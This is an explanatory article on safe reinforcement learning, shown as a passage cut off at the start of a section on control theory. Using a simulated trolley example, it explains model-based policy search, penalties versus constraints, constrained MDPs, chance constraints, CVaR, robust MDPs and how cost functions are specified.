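# Safe Reinforcement Learning by Model-Based Policy Search

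## How a learning agent finds a policy, and why a model of the system helps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that takes actions, improves at a task by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores the result, but nobody tells it the correct action. *Safe Model Based Policy Search*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Polymenakos, 2020), therefore places reinforcement learning between supervised learning, where every example comes with its answer, and unsupervised learning, where there are no answers.

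Trial and error that would be harmless in a video game can break a real machine or injure someone. Safe model-based policy search is one way to reduce that danger. The agent learns a model of how the machine responds, improves its behaviour using the model, and runs the new behaviour on the machine only if the model predicts a low enough risk.

### The vocabulary, with a trolley

As an example, a 1-kilogram trolley starts at rest at the zero mark of a straight track. A motor can push it either way with a force of up to 1 newton. The trolley should come to rest at 0.8 metres and must not pass the 1-metre mark.

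The *state* is whatever the agent needs in order to predict what comes next, here the trolley's position and velocity. Position alone would not do. A trolley standing still at 0.6 metres is in no danger, but one that passes 0.6 metres at 1 metre per second is past saving, because full braking takes about another half metre. The *action* is the force, which the agent picks anew every tenth of a second. A *transition* is one step from a state, under an action, to the next state:

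$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.1\,\frac{a_t}{m} + w_t$$

Here $x$ is position, $v$ velocity, $a$ the force, $m$ the mass and $w$ a small random jolt from the uneven track. The agent measures $x$ and $v$ but does not have the equations. The *reward* might be 1 at the target and fall towards 0 farther away. States, actions, transitions and rewards make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning.

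An *episode* is one run from start to finish, say 100 steps. The *return* is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. The choice of $\gamma$ also affects safety. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a crash ten steps ahead counts about a thousandth as much as a crash now, so the agent has almost no reason to brake in time.

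A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from the current state. For the trolley a simple one is

$$a = -k_1 (x - 0.8) - k_2 v$$

which pushes towards the target and brakes in proportion to speed. With $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 2$, and leaving the jolts aside, the trolley settles at 0.8 metres without overshooting. With $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 0$ nothing brakes it until it has gone past the target, and it swings to 1.6 metres or beyond. A safe learner has to find $k_2 = 2$ without first running $k_2 = 0$.

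### Learning values or searching for policies

One way to find a policy is to learn a *value function*, an estimate of the return that follows from each state, or from each action in each state. Q-learning, a classic algorithm of this kind, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ and corrects it after every transition from $s$ to $s'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

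where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The policy then just picks the action with the highest estimate. *Policy search* skips the detour and adjusts the policy's own parameters to raise the expected return. On the trolley, Q-learning has to fill in a value for every combination of position, velocity and force, while policy search looks for two numbers. Actor-critic methods do both at once.

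Polymenakos considers policy search better suited to physical systems, where states and actions are continuous and an engineer often knows what form a sensible controller should take. Q-learning is also less suitable mathematically because it must find the best action at every step, which is awkward when actions are continuous, and it can diverge when a neural network or other approximation replaces its table of values.

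The usual way to search is to follow the gradient of the expected return. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) derives it in a form that needs no knowledge of the system:

$$\nabla_\theta V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; R(\tau)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(\tau)$ for the return of an episode $\tau$. The transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$. In practice, the agent runs episodes and makes the actions in the good ones more likely. It needs many episodes because each one gives only a noisy estimate. The *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) calls such methods famously data-inefficient.

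### What a model saves

Both routes, as described so far, are *model-free*, meaning that the agent learns values or a policy directly from experience. A *model-based* agent first learns a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses it to work out a policy. Some people also apply the term "model-based" to programs that start with a perfect simulator. AlphaGo, for example, was given the rules of Go, whereas its successor MuZero learned its own model of each game. Polymenakos uses "model-based" only for learned models, which is the relevant sense when nobody has a reliable simulator of the machine.

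A model reduces the interaction needed because it lets the agent reuse data. A record of one push shows what a certain force does at a certain position and velocity, whichever policy produced it, so a model fitted to a few hundred such records can predict what thousands of untried policies would do. Model-free methods typically use a sample once and then discard it, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), though many keep a buffer of old transitions and train on them repeatedly. Even those can struggle on hardware. In *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration*, Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of method on a silicone arm that bends under air pressure. Soft actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm that keeps such a buffer, made no meaningful progress on reaching tasks with twice as much interaction as the model-based methods had. The best model-based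 method brought the arm's tip to within 2 millimetres of its targets on average. The hardware allowed only three repetitions of the training, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Theory also supports using a model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that model-based learning can often reach the best possible sample complexity, meaning the fewest samples for a given accuracy, though it takes more memory and computation. According to the *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), model-based learning likewise has the advantage when interaction is scarce or expensive. A model can also be reused when the task changes. If the trolley's target moves from 0.8 to 0.3 metres, the physics stays the same and the agent can plan for the new target at once, whereas a model-free agent has to start nearly from scratch.

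Learning an accurate model may be harder than learning a good policy. Polymenakos accepts this objection for Atari games, where a model would have to predict hundreds of screens in a row, but argues that physical systems are easier to model because they obey smooth laws. Another problem is *model bias*, where an inaccurate model leads the agent to favour policies that score well because of the model's errors. More data removes this bias if the model had too little, but not if the model is too rigid to represent the true dynamics.

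A model improves safety both by reducing the number of trials and by letting the agent predict what a policy will do before running it. Without a model, the agent has to run the policy to find out.

### The learning loop

Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, turn that into a procedure, building on an earlier policy-search algorithm named PILCO. In outline:

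1. Run an initial policy, often just random actions, and record the transitions.
2. Fit a dynamics model to all the transitions so far.
3. Improve the policy inside the model, by predicting whole episodes and adjusting the parameters.
4. Compute from the same predictions the probability that an episode stays safe. If it falls short of a threshold, go back to step 3 and give safety more weight.
5. Run the policy on the real system, add the new transitions to the data, and return to step 2.

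Step 4 makes the loop safe, but there are gaps before and after it. Nothing checks step 1, because there is no model yet. In one of the paper's experiments, with a simulated swimming robot, the agent acts randomly for ten episodes before the first model is built, and the count of violations excludes those episodes. This hardly matters for the trolley, since a few weak pushes near the zero mark do no harm, but a drone has no similarly harmless way to start.

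The agent may also never find a policy that passes the check. This happened in one of 48 training runs on a simulated task where a car must cross a junction without hitting another car. The run ended without a single trial, so the agent failed to learn, though that is probably better than trying an unsafe policy.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

For step 4, the model has to give a spread as well as a best guess. A prediction that the trolley will stop at 0.95 metres is reassuring if it could be off by one centimetre, but alarming if it could be off by ten. The spread combines two quantities that behave differently.

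*Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, such as the jolts from the track. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data. Suppose the agent gives the trolley the same push from the same state $n$ times, and the jolts scatter the resulting speed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of its prediction for the next push is

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2/n}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

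With $\sigma$ at 0.05 metres per second, the agent can estimate the average effect of a push to within about 0.005 after 100 pushes, but the next push will still scatter by 0.05. More data would not reduce that scatter, so the agent needs to leave a margin by aiming a little shorter or braking a little sooner.

Epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data if the data cover the situations the model must predict. Zheng and colleagues trained a model of a simulated soft arm in an empty workspace, then tested it in a workspace with a solid ball. The model predicted that the arm would pass through the ball. Collecting more data did not by itself fix poor coverage. On the harder of two reaching tasks, random exploration with five times the budget still levelled off well below their directed method, because random pushes tend to cancel out and leave the arm near its resting position.

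Now suppose the trolley has only moved between 0 and 0.5 metres. The track beyond might slope downhill. The only way to find out is to drive there, where a mistake could cause serious damage. This conflict is much of what makes safe exploration difficult.

### Safe during learning, or safe afterwards

"Safe" can describe the final policy or everything the agent does while learning it. A robot that crashes a hundred times in a padded laboratory may end up with an excellent policy. Learning entirely in simulation avoids harm during training, but the agent may still crash when it is first deployed.

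*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) measures this difference in a simulated car-racing task where driving on the grass counts as unsafe. A strong model-free algorithm spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best return. Its final policy still strayed onto the grass because it was trained only to maximize return. Agents trained inside a learned simulator took no unsafe steps during policy training, because they did not act in the actual task at that stage. This count excludes any unsafe steps taken while collecting the data used to build the simulator.

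The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between methods that limit risk across training and exploration and methods that check a proposed plan before the robot carries it out. It warns that methods of the first kind that keep expected cost within a budget guarantee nothing about any single run.

### Why a large penalty is not enough

An obvious shortcut is to keep the algorithm unchanged and subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the trolley passes the mark. Suppose a hurried policy earns a return of 70 and passes the mark in one episode out of ten, while a careful policy earns 60 and never does. The penalty must exceed 100 for the careful policy to score higher. If the hurried policy passes the mark only once in a hundred episodes, the penalty must exceed 1,000. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain from haste divided by the probability of an accident,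 but the agent does not know that probability.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large a penalty has to be when the dynamics contain no randomness. Say an unsafe action leads to disaster within $H$ steps, after which the agent collects $-C$ at every step for ever. Before the disaster it earns at most $r_{\max}$ a step, and by staying safe it would earn at least $r_{\min}$. The unsafe action scores lower whenever

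$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about 0.1 for $H = 10$ and about 6.5 for $H = 200$. A sufficient penalty therefore exists, but $H$ depends on the dynamics, and an agent that knew the dynamics would hardly need the penalty. In practice, according to *ROSARL* (2023), penalties are often arbitrary and an expert has to set them again for each new environment.

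Guessing the penalty weight works badly in experiments. In the junction task, Polymenakos and colleagues tried a fixed penalty at three weights, with 720 trials for each. A weight of 1 led to 614 collisions, a weight of 10 to 32, and a weight of 20 to 81, so a larger weight is not reliably safer. With the swimming robot, raising the weight from 1 to 10 cut the average number of violating steps from 59 to about 1, but the best return fell from 10.6 to 4.8. Larger penalties also reduced violations in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), but violations reached zero only with a safety filter, which replaces a dangerous action before the machine carries it out.

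Sometimes no weight works. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, with $\sin x$ no larger than some limit $\epsilon$ below 1. The solution is where $\sin x = \epsilon$, but minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ never finds it, whatever the weight $c$. For $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and for $c$ above 1 it is at 0, the worst point for the original goal.

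A penalty does even less to prevent crashes during learning than it does in the final policy, because a model-free agent discovers the penalty only by incurring it. In Q-learning, the estimate for "0.95 metres, moving fast" drops only after the trolley has gone past the mark from there. The estimate one step earlier depends on the best action available at 0.95 metres, so it stays high until the agent has tried the other pushes from that state and they have failed too. The low estimates have to spread back in this way to the point where braking would still have helped. A designer can penalise a wider zone around the danger, which prevents some crashes but, as Polymenakos points out, adds more numbers to choose.

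With a model, the agent can learn from predicted penalties without first experiencing the harm. Choosing the penalty's weight still involves guesswork, as the 614 collisions under a model-based method show. Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the required level directly as a constraint and letting the training procedure adjust the weight until the policy meets it. They add that a policy that meets the constraint on the training data may still violate it on new data.

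## Safety in reinforcement learning: limits on cost, probability and risk

A designer who replaces a penalty with a constraint has to decide what to limit. For the trolley, it could be the average number of steps past the 1-metre mark, the chance of passing it at all, or the damage in the worst few episodes. A policy that is safer than another by one of these measures can be less safe by a different one.

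### Changing the goal or changing the exploration

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the field into two branches. The first changes what the agent optimises, for example by adding a limit on accidents. The second keeps the usual goal, expected return, and changes how the agent explores. The agent might start from a human's demonstrations, ask a teacher for advice, or use a measure of risk to decide which new actions to try. In the trolley example, limiting the steps past the mark belongs to the first branch, while having an engineer take over the motor whenever the trolley seems too fast belongs to the second.

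The distinction between changing an agent's goal and changing how it explores is not sharp, since an agent with a different goal will also explore differently. García and Fernández accept this and classify methods by what the designer changed. They add that a new goal alone, like a penalty, does not keep the agent safe while it learns, because without outside knowledge the agent has to encounter a danger before it can learn to avoid it.

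The first branch contains worst-case, risk-sensitive and constrained criteria, plus a few measures from finance. Constrained criteria have since become the most common, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026).

### The constrained Markov decision process

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions to the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an ordinary one. Each cost function $c_i(s,a)$ charges a number for something the designer wants to limit, and each has a *budget* $d_i$:

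$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

The trolley could incur a cost of 1 for each step it spends past the mark. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the average number of such steps per episode. The designer has to decide how much of this cost is tolerable, rather than how much return an accident is worth.

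Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. As Kushwaha and colleagues summarise it, a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that follows the same rule at every time step, but the rule may have to choose actions at random. The trolley shows why randomness can help. In the penalty example, the hurried and careful policies had returns of 70 and 60. If the hurried policy averages 0.1 steps past the mark, it exceeds a budget of 0.05, while the careful policy uses none of it. An agent that flips a coin between them before each episode earns 65 on average, at an average cost of exactly 0.05.

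Mixing works because return and cost both depend linearly on how often the agent takes each action in each state. The problem is therefore a linear program in those frequencies, which standard software can solve if the dynamics are known and there are few states. For larger problems, most algorithms subtract a weighted cost from the return and adjust the weight during training.

Discounting reduces the weight of late costs just as it does for late rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a step that exceeds the limit at the end of a 100-step episode has only 0.37 times the weight of one at the start.

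### Limits on probability

A *chance constraint* limits how often something bad happens, regardless of its size. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint, and two of the differences matter a great deal here. The *per-step* version applies to each moment separately:

$$P(s_t \in \text{unsafe}) \le \delta \quad\text{for every } t$$

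The *joint* version applies to the whole trajectory:

$$P(s_t \in \text{unsafe for at least one } t \le T) \le \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the per-step version barely limits how many episodes contain a violation. If the violations are all concentrated in the same episodes, 1% of episodes are unsafe. If they occur independently, 63% are. If each episode has exactly one violation, at a uniformly distributed step, every episode is unsafe and the policy still satisfies the constraint. An operator who wants the trolley to finish its run undamaged needs the joint version.

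The joint probability is hard to optimise because it is not a sum over steps. Most researchers therefore replace it with something stricter, using the fact that the chance of at least one event cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \;\le\; \sum_t P(s_t \in \text{unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

A limit of $\delta$ on the expected number of unsafe steps therefore guarantees the joint constraint, but it is stricter than the constraint requires. For example, a policy that takes ten unsafe steps in 1% of episodes and none in the rest averages 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, so it violates a limit of 0.05 even though 99% of its episodes have no unsafe steps.

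Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took this route when they trained a humanoid robot and a small drone. A single cost for the whole trajectory tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse, so they assigned a cost to each unsafe step instead and made safe states near the boundary slightly less attractive. They also discounted the cost, which worked better in practice but weakens the guarantee. By their formula, a nominal limit of 5% over 100 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$ guarantees only 8.6%, unless the designer tightens the budget to compensate. In simulation, the humanoid learned to squat and crawl within height limits that an ordinary version of the algorithm violated. The training did not meet all the conditions of the paper's theorems, such as the required number of trial runs, so the guarantee does not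 cover this behaviour.

An *almost-sure* constraint sets the permitted probability of violation to zero. It can apply to the total cost or to every step:

$$P\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\Big) = 1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad P\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le d\big) = 1 \;\text{ for every } t$$

Kushwaha and colleagues give torque limits on robot arms as an example of a per-step constraint, because exceeding the limit even once can ruin the hardware. If the jolts to the trolley never exceed some size, a policy can comply by keeping a wide enough margin from the mark. But no policy can bring the probability of passing the mark to exactly zero if the jolts follow a Gaussian distribution, which has no largest value. Wachi and colleagues say that almost-sure constraints usually give safer behaviour but lower reward.

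A designer can also leave cost out and put a floor under the return $R$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge \alpha \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(R \ge \alpha) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Polymenakos gives the example of finance, where a bad run can wipe out a portfolio, and notes that the floor may apply only to the final policy or to every policy tried during training. García and Fernández recommend a floor when a reasonably good policy already exists and the agent should improve it without falling too far below it. They also describe the version $P(\mathbb{E}[R] \ge \alpha) \ge 1-\varepsilon$. The expectation would be a fixed number if the dynamics were known, but here it is uncertain because the agent has limited data on them. This version therefore protects against uncertainty about the dynamics, while a constraint on $P(R \ge \alpha)$ protects against bad luck in a run.

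A minimum on return is a weak safeguard against physical hazards. Requiring an expected return of at least 65 would allow the hurried trolley policy, which has a return of 70, and rule out the careful one, which has a return of 60.

### Measuring risk: variance, exponential utility and CVaR

Expected return treats a steady 60 and a coin flip between 0 and 120 as equal. Risk measures separate them. The oldest is variance, either as a limit, $\text{Var}(R) \le \alpha$, or as a deduction from the goal:

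$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\text{Var}(R)$$

García and Fernández criticize variance as a measure of risk. It penalizes unexpectedly good outcomes as much as bad ones, and it can understate rare but severe outcomes. A policy with low variance can also be dangerous. For example, a policy that passes the mark for exactly one step in every episode has a cost variance of zero. Variance is still the preferred measure in manufacturing and process control, according to *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), because engineers there already think in terms of process variability and want a single number to adjust.

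*Exponential utility* changes the scale on which returns count:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\text{Var}(R) + O(\beta^2)$$

A negative $\beta$ makes the agent cautious, though some authors use the opposite sign. When $\beta$ is small, the exponential score is close to the mean return minus a multiple of the variance. When it is larger, the higher-order terms dominate. Suppose a fast policy returns 70 in 99 episodes out of 100 and crashes in the other, returning 0, while a steady policy always returns 60. The fast policy's mean return is 69.3. With $\beta = -0.01$ its exponential score is 69.0, so it still beats the steady policy. With $\beta = -0.1$ its score drops to 45.2 and the steady policy wins, but the variance approximation gives 66.9 and still ranks the fast policy first. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) cites this sensitivity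 to the whole distribution as an advantage of the exponential approach, along with easier optimisation than its main competitor, CVaR. The drawback is that few engineers would know whether to set $\beta$ to $-0.01$ or $-0.1$.

Staying inside a safe set turns out to be an exponential criterion too. A trajectory survives if every single step does. Survival therefore depends on a product of per-step probabilities, and a product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, use this to recast safety as a problem of maximising

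$$\lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\log P(\text{no unsafe state in } n \text{ steps})$$

A $\lambda$ of $-0.001$ means roughly a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of cases. For an episode's total cost $C$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

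where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes stays at or below. With $\alpha = 0.95$ this averages the worst 5%. Conventions vary here as well. *R2L* (2025) applies CVaR to returns and therefore averages the lowest values, with its parameter standing for the size of the tail itself. A constraint $\text{CVaR}_{0.95}(C) \le d$ takes the place of the expected-cost limit in a CMDP, and McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, among others, train agents under constraints of this kind.

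In a task with many steps, the designer can apply the risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode, or recursively, to what lies ahead at each step. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) describes this choice as fundamental. The recursive form makes planning easier because the agent can work backwards from the end, but the caution compounds. With CVaR at 5%, two steps of recursion concentrate on the worst 5% of the worst 5%, or one case in 400, so a risk level that sounds moderate can make the agent very cautious.

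### When the model itself is uncertain

Variance, exponential utility, CVaR, the CMDP and the chance constraints, as defined so far, all describe the spread of outcomes under one set of dynamics. They cover aleatoric uncertainty, such as the jolts from the track. If the agent calculates them from a learned model that is wrong, the results are wrong too, so a small CVaR does not mean the agent is safe.

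A *robust Markov decision process* deals with epistemic uncertainty. Instead of one transition function it has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of them, and the agent maximises its expected return under the least favourable member:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[R]$$

A designer can treat cost in the same way, with a budget that must hold for every member of the set. Suppose the agent knows only that the trolley weighs between 1 and 1.25 kilograms. At 1 metre per second, full braking takes 0.5 metres for the lightest trolley and 0.625 for the heaviest, so to stop by the mark the agent has to start braking at 0.375 metres instead of 0.5. More data make the robust policy less cautious: if later pushes narrow the range to between 1 and 1.05 kilograms, the agent can wait until 0.475 metres to brake.

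The expectation in the formula still averages over the jolts from the track, so a robust agent that considers only expected cost can accept rare accidents under every model in its set. If those accidents matter, the agent also needs a chance constraint or CVaR. Choosing the set is also difficult because the guarantee no longer holds if the set leaves out the true dynamics, but if it includes implausibly bad ones, the trolley may never leave the zero mark.

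García and Fernández distinguish this from an older worst-case criterion that takes the minimum over random outcomes instead of over models. In their example, one policy earns 311 on average but sometimes only 44, while another always earns 310 (leaving out a later reward that both receive). The criterion picks the second, which seems sensible, but it would still do so if the first earned 44 only once in a billion runs, which seems too cautious. In a test on a simulated cliff, an algorithm of this type was so pessimistic that its caution did more harm than good.

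As a compromise between relying on one model and planning for the worst one, the agent can keep a probability distribution over models and apply CVaR to it, averaging over only the least favourable models. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for unknown transition probabilities. The same CVaR formula then covers epistemic uncertainty, so what a "5% CVaR" protects against depends on whether the 5% refers to episodes or models.

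The two kinds of caution are also related mathematically. García and Fernández report that maximising exponential utility is equivalent to solving a robust problem, in which an imaginary opponent may change the probabilities of the outcomes but incurs a larger penalty the further it moves them. For the fast policy above with $\beta = -0.1$, the opponent's best move is to raise the chance of a crash from 1% to about 92%. This suggests that $-0.1$ is a more cautious setting than it looks.

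### Two policies with the same expected cost

The measures rank policies differently even in a simple case. Suppose each step past the mark has a cost of 1. Policy A is past the mark for one step in 10% of episodes, and policy B is past it for ten steps in 1% of episodes.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Safer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.1 | 0.1 | equal |
| Probability of a clean episode | 0.90 | 0.99 | B |
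| Variance of cost | 0.09 | 0.99 | A |
| Mean cost, worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 2 | A |
| Mean cost, worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 10 | A |
| Largest possible cost | 1 | 10 | A |

One in ten of policy A's episodes has a cost of 1, so its worst 5% all have a cost of 1. A fifth of policy B's worst 5% have a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of 0, so the average is 2. Over the worst 10% of episodes, both policies average 1.

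McCarthy and colleagues also give a shorter formula for CVaR, which averages all costs at or above the 95% quantile. It works for continuous costs but not here. At least 95% of B's episodes have zero cost, so the quantile is 0, and the formula averages over every episode and gives 0.1 instead of 2. The integral gives the correct CVaR for collision counts.

How the two policies compare under a per-step chance constraint depends on when their bad steps occur. If B's ten bad steps always fall at the same ten moments, its risk never exceeds 1% at any step. A's risk reaches 10% at step 60 if its bad step always comes then, but if its bad step is equally likely to fall at each of B's ten moments, the two policies have the same risk at every step.

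Which policy is safer depends on what lies past the mark. If it is a wall, the first step past the mark does the damage, and B is safer because it hits the wall a tenth as often. If it is a heater that slowly melts the wheels, A's brief visits are harmless, but B's ten steps may cause damage. The choice of measure therefore depends on the kind of harm and has little to do with how cautious the designer wants to be.

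### The objection to expected cost

The CMDP with a per-step cost treats A and B as equal under a wall-type hazard, which is hard to defend. More generally, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that an optimal CMDP policy may mix infrequent catastrophic behaviour with frequent over-caution. The coin-flipping trolley is a mild case, since it is too careful half the time and too hurried the other half, yet its expected cost exactly meets the budget. Lin and colleagues object that an expected total spreads the danger at one state over the whole trajectory. For example, a car has to keep its distance from other cars at every moment, and a long gap now does not make up for a collision later.

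A guarantee that holds "with high probability" can hide the problem, because that probability may not be the chance that an episode is safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusually clear about this. Under its theorem, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, every policy the agent runs during learning keeps its expected cost within the budget. With $\delta = 0.025$ and a budget of 0.1, there is at least a 95% chance that all the policies are within budget, but even then each may pass the mark in one episode out of ten.

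Defenders of the CMDP can reply that a different cost function solves this problem. If the trolley incurs a cost of 1 only the first time it passes the mark, the undiscounted expected cost equals the probability of an unsafe episode. A then has an expected cost of 0.1, and B has an expected cost of 0.01. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this construction, a cost of 1 on entering a failure state, as a way to limit the probability of failure. If the episode continues after the failure, the state must also record whether the trolley has already passed the mark. With that addition, the CMDP expresses the joint chance constraint exactly and avoids the excess caution of counting unsafe steps.

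*State augmentation*, the general name for adding such information, can do more. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn a limit on total cost into a limit on each step by tracking the remaining budget $\eta$:

$$\eta_0 = d, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

If no step in an episode costs more than the remaining budget, the total cost of that episode stays within $d$, not just the average across episodes. A trolley that tracks its remaining budget can act differently once it has used two of its three allowed steps past the mark, which it could not do from position and velocity alone. Sauté RL, an algorithm from 2022, combines budget tracking with a reshaped reward, aiming to satisfy constraints almost surely.

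Moghimi and Ávila Pires add a different cost. They charge only for the part of an episode's total that exceeds the budget $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - b,\, 0)\big] \le 0$$

Taken literally, this is an almost-sure constraint, because numbers that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero. In practice they allow a small tolerance. They tested the method on a task from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated benchmarks. In the task, a car drives to a goal past hazards with a cost budget of 25. A version of their agent that limited the mean cost averaged 24.4, within the budget, but went over 25 in 36% of episodes, with an average cost of 46 in those episodes. The version that limited the excess went over in 9% of episodes, which is still far from satisfying the constraint almost surely, and averaged 31 when it did. Its return was 33.3, compared with 34.0 for the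 mean-cost version and 36.7 for a plain CMDP agent without the added state, which exceeded the budget in 29% of episodes. Because the plain agent had the higher return, the loss from the stricter rule is closer to 9% than to the 2% measured against the mean-cost version.

Stricter rules can also be harder to learn. McCarthy and colleagues trained agents in a small maze with two paths to the goal. The short path usually has a low cost, but a guard occasionally makes it very high, while the long path has a fixed, acceptable cost. An agent that considered only expected cost took the short path. An existing algorithm that limited CVaR should have learned to take the long one, but when the guard was rare enough, its agent took neither path and never reached the goal. The researchers think it overestimated the cost of the long path and so never explored it enough to correct the estimate. Their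 own method uses the disagreement between several learned estimates to identify actions whose cost might be low, then tries them, and it found the long path. The agent needed to be cautious about the guard but optimistic about costs it was still uncertain of, and it is easy to confuse the two in a single "risk" setting. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also notes theoretical hardness results for constraints that must hold with certainty at every step.

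The reply is therefore right about what a CMDP can express, but less convincing as a description of current practice. Kushwaha and colleagues still treat expected total cost as the standard case in 2026. The usual Safety Gymnasium evaluation checks only whether the average cost is below 25, so a method can pass even if its cost is very high in rare episodes.

### Who writes the cost function

All these limits apply to a cost or a set of unsafe states that someone has specified, usually the engineer or researcher who sets up the task. When Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid to walk, the safe set required a minimum height for the robot's base, limits on its roll and pitch, and a centre of pressure within the area around its feet. These are reasonable conditions for not falling over, but they don't cover bystanders, so the robot could meet every limit and still walk into someone.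 In other applications the constraints come from outside the engineering team. García and Fernández describe a tax-collection system at the New York State tax department whose constraints were legal, commercial and organisational.

Omitting a hazard from the cost function is worse than assigning it too low a cost. A low cost still gives the agent some reason to avoid the hazard, and the recorded cost shows that something is wrong. Suppose the trolley's motor overheats under constant full force, but the cost function covers only the 1-metre mark. The agent may well choose full force because it saves time, and the measured cost will be zero until the motor burns out. Tightening the budget or switching from expected cost to CVaR would change nothing, since the worst 5% of episodes also have a recorded cost of zero.

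Combining several hazards into one cost causes a milder version of this problem. In another Safety Gymnasium task, the single cost adds up time in hazardous areas, contact with vases and the speed of vases that the car has knocked. An agent that sees only the total can trade one against another. Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave each its own budget and found that relaxing only the limit on hazardous areas raised that cost from 2.7 to 5.9 and left the cost for moving vases about the same. With a budget of 15 for each, the agent also received more reward than the version with a single cost, 14.2 against 12.5, at a lower total cost. Separate budgets make the designer state which harms matter and by how much, but they do not help with hazards the designer has left out.

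A good learned dynamics model could predict the motor's temperature if temperature were part of the state, but it would not by itself classify 150 degrees as unsafe. Kushwaha and colleagues regard specifying the right objective as complementary to safe reinforcement learning, and point to benchmarks such as AI Safety Gridworlds and SafeLife that test for unwanted side effects. A more general rule is that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. This covers some hazards that nobody listed, since many kinds of damage are irreversible. Polymenakos warns that the rule can be hard to apply in practice, because the states in such models rarely include information such as the condition of the machine's parts. For example, a trolley with a cracked axle can return to the zero mark, and its position and velocity would not show the damage.

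## Safety in control theory and formal verification: stability, safe sets and logical rules

Control engineers kept machines within limits long before reinforcement learning existed, and computer scientists developed their own methods for proving that a program never does something forbidden. Both groups ask whether a machine can still end up in danger from a given state, which an average cost does not show. They usually calculate the answer from a model before the machine moves.

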